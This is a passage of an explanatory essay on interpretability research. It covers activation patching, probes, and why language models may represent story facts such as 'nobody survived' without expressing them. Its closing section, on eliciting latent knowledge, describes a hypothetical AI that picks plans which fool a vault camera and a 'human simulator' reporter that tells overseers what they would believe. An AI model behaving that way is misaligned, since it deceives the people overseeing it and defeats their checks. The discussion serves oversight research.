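3. The question puts another copy of "second character" and "second container" at the final token, the colon after "Answer". This pointer matches the address at "coffee", so the model retrieves "second drink".
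4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the final token carries "second drink", which now serves as a pointer itself.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, this pointer leads back to "coffee" and the model retrieves the word.

The model determines which drink is needed before it retrieves the drink's name. To test this, the researchers wrote a source story with the characters in reverse order and new drinks. Carla first fills her cup with tea, and then Bob fills his bottle with something else, so the answer to the same question is "tea". They copied the activations at the final colon from the run on this story into the run on the original story, one layer at a time.

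| Layers patched | Answer in the original story | What the patch seems to carry |
|---|---|---|
| None | Coffee | Nothing |
| 34 to 52 | Beer | "First drink" |
| After 56 | Tea | The word "tea" |

"Beer" is the important result. Neither run would have given this answer by itself, and the source story doesn't mention beer. But if the patch carries "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story, which is beer.

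Other explanations predict different results. If those activations played no part in the answer, the model would still have said "coffee". If they already contained the answer, it would have said "tea". If the patch had merely made the model name one of the story's two drinks at random, it would have said "beer" about half the time, but the effect was consistent across these layers. The result is therefore far more likely under the proposed mechanism than under these alternatives. In a story with only two drinks, the patch could conceivably mean "the other drink" instead of "the first drink". This is less likely because the researchers found the same mechanism in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, with three characters, containers and drinks.

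Another experiment changed only the order of the two sentences. The researchers replaced the activations at "beer" with those at "beer" in the reordered story, and did the same for "coffee". Each drink had the same owner and container in both versions, yet the model's answer switched to the other drink. This is hard to explain unless those activations carry labels for the order.

### When one character can see another

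In some of the stories, Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he should believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues patched activations from stories like these into stories in which one character couldn't see the other's actions. If the patch worked, the model's answer would change from "unknown" to the drink.

Patching the sentence about who can see whom worked in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and the words after it worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places did. The researchers explain this by another lookback. By layer 24, the model has put one copy of a label at the sentence about seeing and another at the question. The lookback needs the two copies to match, so it fails when only one is changed. The researchers are less sure what this lookback retrieves, but think it is probably the ordering label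 of the character being watched.

### How far the mechanism extends

These experiments give a thorough account of a very narrow task. The stories come from four templates, and the prompt instructs the model to track each character's beliefs. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly, so the results don't show what happens when it makes a mistake. The model is also always answering a question, and nobody has shown that it uses the same process when it continues a story freely.

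The researchers found the same mechanism in two other models, but they had chosen all three models because they were good at the task. The 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 was right only 72% of the time when the stories left out the sentences about who can see whom, and 31% of the time when the stories included them. With three characters, none of the three main models consistently handled who could see whom. Patching gave similar results on some stories from an existing test of beliefs, although the labels were in a different part of the activations.

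Ordering labels also become less reliable in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" in nine models. With 20 entries, order accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour for entries in the middle. When the model relied on order there, it often picked a neighbouring entry. Models also used two other methods: finding "Ann" through the word "pie", and following a direct pointer to "Ann". Adding about 10,000 tokens of filler almost eliminated information about order for the first half of the list, apart from the first entry. This problem would arise in a novel but not in a story as short as Harold's.

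### Facts that the model stores but doesn't retrieve

Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, measured the gap between what a model stores and what it retrieves. Their texts list the contents of several boxes and then give an instruction that names no objects, such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B". After the model had read everything, they hid the earlier sentences and asked it what was in one of the boxes. Any correct answer had to come from what the model had stored at the swap instruction.

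Three unmodified models answered at most 6% of these questions correctly. The researchers then trained a small add-on that changed how a model read its stored activations but not the activations themselves. With it, the models answered between 75% and 100% correctly, so the information had been there all along. (As with other trained decoders, the add-on may have done some of the work. Wu and Shomali say that they can't tell whether it looks the answer up or computes it.)

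The unmodified models did use the stored information, but mostly to select which earlier parts of the text to draw on. In a similar test with code, b is 18, c is 20, and the program sets a to b + 1, so the correct value of a is 19. The researchers patched in activations from a line that set a to c + 1. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 then answered 21 in 64% of cases, compared with 1% without the patch, although the program text still set a to b + 1.

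A model can also store a fact in two places and use the less suitable one. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", Tang and colleagues could decode the jar's removal at both the word "jar" and the box number. Erasing this information at the box number made no difference to CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model, but erasing it at "jar" made the model list the jar as still in the box. So the model seems to mark the jar as gone from everywhere, not just from Box 2.

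That led the researchers to predict a strange mistake. If a hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama left it out of Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama did so in 49%. Erasing the mark corrected about two thirds of CodeLlama's errors. The researchers predicted the mistake from the activations before they looked for it in the output, which is good evidence that they had found its cause.

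*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) had already reported that models often failed to use crucial information from a long text in their answers, even though probes could identify where it was. The newer experiments begin to explain how this could happen. A model stores facts at or near the words that state them and retrieves them when a later word depends on them, so it can store a fact without retrieving it.

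This suggests an untested interpretation of Harold's last paragraph. A question about Carla's cup names both Carla and the cup, which gives the model a pointer to the right place in the story. "Will always be remembered by" calls for a group of people but doesn't mention the darkness or the end of the world, so it may not have produced a pointer to the sentence in which the world ended. The commenter's question about a continuity error may have supplied that pointer.

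Even if this is right, retrieving the sentence wouldn't have been enough, because ChatGPT would still have had to infer from it that nobody was alive.

### Removing the parts that respond to stories

Another way to test whether a model uses what it represents is to remove part of the model and see what gets worse. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for components that are more active the more story-like a text is. They scored passages on whether someone takes action, whether events follow in sequence, and whether the reader can picture a world. The clearest results came from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's activations into many simpler parts. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they selected 1,211 features, about 0.1% of the total.

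Removing these features made the model worse at predicting the next word, particularly in story-like texts. The correlation between how story-like a text was and how much worse the predictions became was 0.84, compared with 0.04 for removing the same number of random features. The model's own writing also became less story-like. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, it normally wrote about someone hitting a pothole. Without the features most closely tied to characters, it began, "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience."

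The researchers then tested the models on choosing the right ending for a four-sentence story, answering questions about events in personal blogs, and, as a control, answering elementary science questions.

| Test | Model | Original score | Change without story features | Change without random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings (English) | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 82.7% | −11.6 points | −2.6 points |
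| Story endings (English) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.0% | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| Questions about blogs | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 42.6% | −6.2 | −3.4 |
| Questions about blogs | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.2% | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Science questions | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 69.4% | −0.5 | −3.1 |
| Science questions | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 86.9% | −0.5 | −0.2 |

So the features do contribute to choosing endings, and removing them doesn't damage the models in general. But Llama still chose the right ending about 78% of the time without them, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of its ability to choose endings must come from something else.

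The control is also weaker than it looks. Features that respond to stories are probably less active in science questions, so removing them would do little harm there, whatever they do in stories. The random features weren't chosen to be as active as the selected ones, which may exaggerate the difference on stories. Many of the selected features also seem to respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences. A simple classifier could pick most of the right endings in the original Story Cloze Test from their style alone, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect a reduced ability to judge style rather than to follow the plot.

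The more basic problem is that representing a text as a story is different from representing what happens in it. Harold's story is equally story-like whether the darkness destroys the world or only his pond, so these features should be about equally active in both versions. The model therefore can't use them to determine whether anyone survived. If anything, features that make a text more like a typical story might make the line about remembering Harold more likely.

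### A patching test for the goose story

To test whether a model uses the fact that nobody is alive, we can adapt the drinks experiment to the earlier stories in which the geese fly to an island or a hill and the darkness swallows one of them. This time the darkness also takes Harold. We measure the probabilities of the endings "Geese told their goslings about him" and "Nobody was left to tell his story".

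In the target story, the geese are on the island and the darkness swallows the hill, so they survive. We patch in activations from the end of the sentence about the darkness in each of two source stories:

| Source story | If the patch carries only which place was swallowed | If the patch carries whether anyone is alive |
|---|---|---|
| Geese on the hill, island swallowed (they survive) | Goslings become less likely | No change |
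| Geese on the hill, hill swallowed (they die) | No change | Goslings become less likely |

In the first row, the geese survive in both the source and the target. If patching still made the ending about the goslings less likely, that would be a result neither story would produce unpatched, like the answer "beer". It would mean that the model had combined "the island was swallowed" from one story with "the geese are on the island" from the other.

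The opposite pattern would suggest that the model had already computed whether anyone was alive. It could also mean that the patch carried both the geese's location and the place that was swallowed, and that the model combined them later. Either way, the model would be using what happened in the story to choose the ending.

If neither patch changes anything, the model may not gather the facts until it uses them, as Tang and colleagues found with boxes. We would then add the same opening words of an ending to each story and patch those words instead. Tang and colleagues also warn that patching isn't designed to detect the absence of something, so it helps to include an ending that should become more likely when everyone is dead. We would need many stories, and as a control we should also patch between stories with the same events but different names, which should change very little.

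To investigate the slip itself, we could collect stories in which everyone dies but the model still writes that the hero "will always be remembered by" someone. We would run each story again with a reminder that nobody survived, and keep the ones where the reminder fixes the ending. We would then copy the activations at "remembered by" from the run with the reminder into the run without it, focusing on the middle layers because a patch near the top might only carry over the next word. If the model stops mentioning survivors, the fact that everyone died was probably missing at that point, since supplying it was enough to fix the ending. If the model still mentions survivors, the fact may have been there already but was outweighed by the usual ending.

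All of this requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers would have to use an open model. Their results would be only indirect evidence about the ChatGPT model that wrote Harold's story.

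## When the signs disagree

A language model can show one sign of understanding a story but not another. De Langis and colleagues measured three signs (sensitivity, decodability and report) on the same 25 pairs of short stories. Eighteen pairs came from earlier research on human readers, and the researchers wrote the other seven with Claude's help and revised them after feedback from psychologists. The stories in each pair differ in only one passage. In one pair, for example, Mary has either been a strict vegetarian for ten years or never worried about her diet, and in both versions she later orders a cheeseburger and fries.

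The researchers tested six open models in four ways:

- Perplexity at the order: is the sentence less probable when Mary is a vegetarian? (Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, so 3 bits per token is a perplexity of 8.)
- Probe at the order: can a linear probe tell the two versions apart from the activations at the end of that sentence?
- Probe at the end: can it still do so at the last token of the story?
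- Rating: does the model rate the coherent version as more coherent, on a scale from 1 to 7?

| Model | Perplexity at the order | Probe at the order | Probe at the end | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 88.0% | 85.0% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 88.0% | 94.2% | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 68.9% | 80.0% | 68.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 83.0% | 95.8% | 81.7% | 70.7% |
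| R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion (reasoning) | 84.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion (reasoning) | 77.2% | 84.2% | 62.5% | 73.7% |

Guessing would score 50%. The probes at the order did better than the ratings in every model, often by a wide margin. Even the best rater, the larger Llama, gave the incoherent stories an average of 4.61 out of 7, which is above the middle of the scale, and the coherent ones 6.47. The smaller Qwen2.5's 72% is hard to reconcile with its average ratings, which were 6.63 for coherent stories and 6.61 for incoherent ones. Asking the models to judge "true or false" whether each story was coherent didn't help, and on the whole neither did written reasoning. At one point Qwen3 called it "a bit odd" that a character exercised before and after his walks, though this didn't contradict anything in the story.

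The comparison favours the probes, though. The researchers gave the probe and the perplexity measure a large hint by picking out the sentence where the contradiction occurs. These methods only had to classify that sentence, while a model rating the story had to find it first. The probes had also been trained on labelled examples of the task, and the models hadn't.

De Langis and colleagues point out that, despite the drop at the end of the story, the information may remain in the activations at the cheeseburger sentence, where attention heads can still retrieve it. With only 50 stories, a probe that guessed would usually score between about 36% and 64%, and the best score across all layers will often be near the top of that range. So the smaller models' scores at the end of the story may be no better than chance. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have come out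 since.

### Traits and settings

In 15 of the 25 pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. In the other 10, an event clashes with the setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert. De Langis and colleagues report that the models were more sensitive to the clashes with settings. They suggest that models rely more on general knowledge about deserts than on what the story has established about Mary.

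This would matter for Harold, whose world is over only because his story makes it so. But the perplexity evidence for it is weak. In the 18 original pairs, the larger Llama's average perplexity rose from 6.3 to 11.7 for traits and from 16.0 to 31.3 for settings. The increase was larger for settings in absolute terms, but both averages nearly doubled, which is about 1 extra bit of surprisal per token. Across the six models, average perplexity rose by a factor of about 1.8 for traits and 1.9 for settings, and in two models the factor was larger for traits. Most of the difference in absolute terms comes from the setting sentences being less predictable to begin with.

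The probes generally did better on settings, but there were only 10 pairs of one kind and 15 of the other. The comparison with people is also inconclusive. Human readers took an average of about 1.97 seconds to read the critical sentence in the setting stories and 1.91 in the trait stories, which is not a significant difference. But these averages don't show how much a contradiction slows readers down in each kind of story, which is the relevant question, and the researchers had too little data to test that.

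### Contradiction or surprise?

A cheeseburger is a surprising order for a vegetarian, so a probe that separates the two versions may be detecting only surprise. To check, de Langis and colleagues used a third version of each story, which keeps the inconsistent passage and then explains it away. In Mary's case, her friend Joan had overheard people at a party talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary, so the cheeseburger order is no longer inconsistent.

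If the activations mark contradiction, probes should easily separate the explained stories from the incoherent ones. They mostly couldn't:

| Model | Incoherent or coherent | Incoherent or explained | Coherent or explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 58% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 92% | 64% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 81% | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 83% | 44% | 43% |
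| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 89% | 62% | 53% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 80% | 48% | 53% |

De Langis and colleagues take the middle column as a sign that the models track what usually happens in stories and don't build a situation model. The food order is still unexpected after the earlier mentions of health food, and the probes can hardly distinguish it from a real contradiction.

The last column doesn't fit this explanation. If the probes were detecting only surprise, they should have separated the explained stories from the coherent ones, where the cheeseburger isn't surprising, but they were at chance on that comparison too.

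The three columns are difficult to reconcile. If scores within each group follow a bell curve, as d-prime assumes, a probe that is right 85% of the time implies two groups about 2 standard deviations apart. Wherever the explained stories fall on the line between those groups, they must be at least 1 standard deviation from one of them, so a probe using that line should be right about 70% of the time in one of the other two columns. No probe in those columns got past 64%. The most likely reason is that each comparison had its own probe, trained on a few dozen stories, and some of these probes missed real differences. Training one probe on the ordinary pairs and using it to classify the explained stories would be more informative. If it labels most of them incoherent, it has probably learned to detect surprise.

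Single sentences provide better evidence that models can distinguish impossible events from unlikely ones. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). They took pairs of sentences describing different kinds of event and subtracted one sentence's activations at the final full stop from the other's. They averaged these differences to get a direction for each distinction, then tested whether the directions could sort pairs from other datasets.

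In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did as well as sentence probability or better on every distinction that could be tested. This held even for pairs designed to mislead, such as research funded by a microscope (inconceivable but on topic) and research funded by a traveller (improbable but off topic). Michaelov and colleagues had found that models often give the less plausible sentence in such pairs the higher probability. So a model's activations can contain a distinction that sentence probability doesn't reliably show. However, as models grow or train for longer, they first learn to separate nonsense from everything else, and only at the end to tell the improbable from the impossible.

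These events are impossible in any ordinary setting, whereas people often remember fallen heroes, and only the end of Harold's world makes that impossible. We could test whether the distinction between impossible and unlikely carries over to his story by comparing it with the earlier version, in which the world survives but Harold slips away at night and tells nobody. The sentence about those who heard his story might be equally surprising after both versions. If the model's activations on that sentence lie further towards "impossible" when the world has ended, the model is treating the admirers as more than unlikely.

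### A misplaced threshold

Little of what the probes detected showed up in the models' ratings. The models may have known about the contradictions and failed to express it. It is also possible that a model that rates nearly everything 6 out of 7 is using the scale badly.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 600 sets of premises, each once with a conclusion that follows and once with a conclusion that one edit had made invalid. Asked whether the conclusion followed, the model answered YES all 1,200 times. It was right half the time, but its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

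A linear probe on the model's activations scored an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one. The researchers trained the probe on 29 forms of argument and tested it on a 30th, repeating this for each form, so it couldn't succeed by recognising the form.

It looks as though the model knew the answers and kept them to itself. But the researchers then checked the scores from which the model chooses its answer:

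margin = score(YES) − score(NO)

The model answers YES whenever the margin is above 0. All 1,200 margins were above 0, but they had an AUC of 0.887 because valid conclusions usually had larger margins than invalid ones. For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.6 and an invalid one has a margin of 2.3, the model answers YES to both, even though its scores rank them correctly.

Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.93, without changing anything inside the model, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers chose the threshold using 29 forms of argument and tested it on the 30th. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%. It also moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold to almost exactly on it, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed much the same. So most of what the probe found was already in the output. The remaining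 difference, between 0.887 and 0.964, was small, and it shrank to about 0.01 in versions of the model with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The 0.96 also overstates how well the model follows an argument. A probe scored 0.82 when the model had seen only the conclusion, presumably because some of the edited conclusions sound odd. The best evidence that the model follows the argument comes from conclusions in which two things had swapped roles, so the wording didn't help. On those, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

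Errors at the last step can also come from something other than the threshold. The 8-billion-parameter model got only 84.8% because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. When the researchers asked for "A" or "B" instead, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. It had separated the conclusions almost perfectly but attached the letters the wrong way round, which no change of threshold can fix.

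### Three cases, applied to the goose

Suppose that a model's answers are no better than chance. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations, which a researcher can separate by measuring the output scores and then training a probe:

| Case | Output scores | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict is in the output, but the threshold is misplaced | Well above chance | At least as good | A new threshold or worked examples |
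| The verdict is hidden from the output | Near chance | Well above chance | Access to the activations |
| The verdict is absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that only extracts what is already there |

The last case uses mazes. An ant makes a series of moves, such as 3 units left and 2 units up, and the model has to judge whether it ends at a given position. The small model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the output scores had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so neither did much better than chance. For two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests that the model had partly worked out the position and that some of this information didn't reach the output.

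To apply the procedure to Harold, we can use the stories in which the geese fly to an island or a hill and the darkness swallows one of them:

1. Write several hundred of these stories, half of them with survivors, and ask after each one whether anyone is left alive. If the answers are mostly right, there is no gap to explain.
2. If the model answers YES every time, subtract its score for NO from its score for YES, and check whether the result is usually higher when somebody has survived.
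3. If it isn't, train a probe on some of the stories and test it on others with different places and characters, using the controls for what the words alone give away.

The same idea works for continuations. Here the margin is the difference in surprisal between two endings, "Nobody was left to tell his story" and "Geese told their goslings about him". Suppose the ending with the goslings is ahead by 6 bits when the geese have survived and by 3 bits when they are all dead. If these were the only two possible endings, the model would write about goslings 98% of the time when the geese had survived and 89% of the time when they were dead. Readers would see goslings in nearly every story and conclude, as Marcello did, that the model had no picture of the world, even though its odds of writing about goslings were eight times lower when the geese were dead.

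In this example the cliché works like the misplaced threshold. It favours mourners so strongly that the facts of the story affect the probabilities but hardly ever change the ending. This may be how Harold's last paragraph came about. If so, examples of bleak endings in the prompt might have corrected it, but they would also have encouraged bleak endings for stories with survivors. A researcher would need to test stories with and without survivors to see whether the examples helped.

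Villuri and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on logic and maze tasks with one-word answers. In a story, each kind of ending can be worded in thousands of ways, so a single pair of sentences can't capture a model's preference between two kinds. How often story errors are threshold errors is therefore an open question. An easy first step would be to compare the scores for "True" and "False" behind each model's verdict on the coherence of the stories about Mary.

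Some evidence comes from a test closer to stories, in which the model has to match names to tasks given earlier in the text. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model lists of six pairs followed by distracting text. The fully trained model got 272 of 400 questions wrong, but a probe recovered the right answer from its activations in 225 of those cases. When they pushed the activations towards the probe's answer, accuracy on all 400 questions rose from 32% to 75%.

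They warn against concluding that the output had lost the information. In their counterexample, a model always scores "somebody is alive" at 0, and scores "nobody is alive" at −1 when this is true and −2 when it is false. The model always chooses "somebody", so a probe could beat it on every story without survivors, but the second score still shows exactly which stories those are. A fair test compares a probe on the activations with a probe on the full set of output scores. When they ran this test on the activations just before the output, they found no detectable advantage for the activations on the model's errors. But both probes did badly, with 14% and 18% of answers right, so the test could easily have missed an advantage. It also can't show whether information was lost earlier, between the middle layers, where probes work best, and the last one.

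### Facts that a model never writes

The strongest case for a large gap concerns facts learned in training. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked models about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, paired correct answers with incorrect ones, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. An external score comes from the model's output probabilities, and an internal score comes from a probe. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks the answers better than any external score does.

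One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and ranked only 3 of the 8 pairs correctly. It ranked 5 correctly when the researchers asked it whether each answer was true and used the probability of "True", and the probe ranked all 8 correctly.

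On average, the internal score was 40% higher than the best external one, with gaps of 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. If stories work the same way, a model could represent that nobody is alive and still never write an ending that reflects it, however many we sampled.

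A misplaced threshold can't explain this, because Gekhman and colleagues measured only how the answers ranked, and shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. A preference for particular answers could explain some of it, since "BMW" is a far more common phrase than "Volvo Buses", just as mourners are more common than silence at the end of a fable. The studies also differ in that Villuri and colleagues' model could work out its verdict from the premises it was given, as a reader of Harold's story can, while Gekhman and colleagues' models had to recall obscure facts from training.

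The probe has an unfair advantage in studies like these because it is trained on answers marked right or wrong, while the model answers without that training. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for this by fine-tuning GPT2-XL on correct answers. The fine-tuned model's answers then beat a probe on the original model in two of three tests, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points, and lost by 1.7 points in the third.

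"Cognitive Dissonance" examines why probes and answers disagree, and distinguishes three situations. In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe and the answers are each better on different questions. In "deception", a term taken from earlier work and not meant to imply intention, both are confident and only the probe is right. In two of the three tests, confident disagreement was rare, and the answers were right where the probe was wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Averaging the two beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

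The exception was a set of true and false claims, where "deception" was fairly common. The two models answered 50.4% and 51.1% of that set correctly. Villuri and colleagues' small model also scored 50%, by always giving the same answer, so some of this apparent deception may come from another misplaced threshold. The paper doesn't test that, but it says a better prompt would probably have changed the results.

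Later work mostly finds that activations add some information beyond the output scores, but less than a comparison with the model's answers suggests. Carmichael's *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports that controlling for output confidence removes 60% of the probe's signal on average across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to information from the output raised the AUC for detecting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions by 0.03 in one model and 0.06 in another.

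### Eliciting latent knowledge

People who oversee AI systems mostly see what the systems write, which isn't enough if a model can work out something important and not mention it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates a general form of this problem with an AI system that controls the defences of a vault holding a diamond. The system considers many possible plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

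Some plans would fool the camera. For example, a thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. To predict the resulting video correctly, the system must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its computation, but the video it outputs would still show the diamond in place.

A language model outputs text that is likely to come next, and that text need not include what the model has inferred. If the narrator of a story is lying, the best prediction of the next sentence is another lie. *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of an AI that replies in Danish that it doesn't speak Danish, because a denial is the most probable reply.

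Christiano and colleagues consider training a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. People would train it on cases simple enough for them to know the right answer, and hope it stays honest in cases they can't judge. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training: a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has worked out, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers whenever people are right, and wherever people make mistakes, the simulator fits the training data better. ARC, the research centre that published their report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

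A probe can learn the mistakes of the people who label its training data. Frick and Schüler's readers missed many of the contradictions in short stories, and a probe trained on labels from readers like these would fit the labels best by missing the same contradictions. Stories built from templates avoid this problem because the correct labels are known. Nobody has a full set of correct labels for a long novel, or for an AI system's account of its own work.

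The three cases matter because they require different kinds of access. If the verdict is in the output scores, an overseer who can see those scores may not need the activations. Villuri and colleagues set the threshold without labels by assuming that half the conclusions were valid and using the median margin, and they again got 81%. But they needed the answer key to calculate that figure, and an overseer would need one to tell which of the three cases applied.
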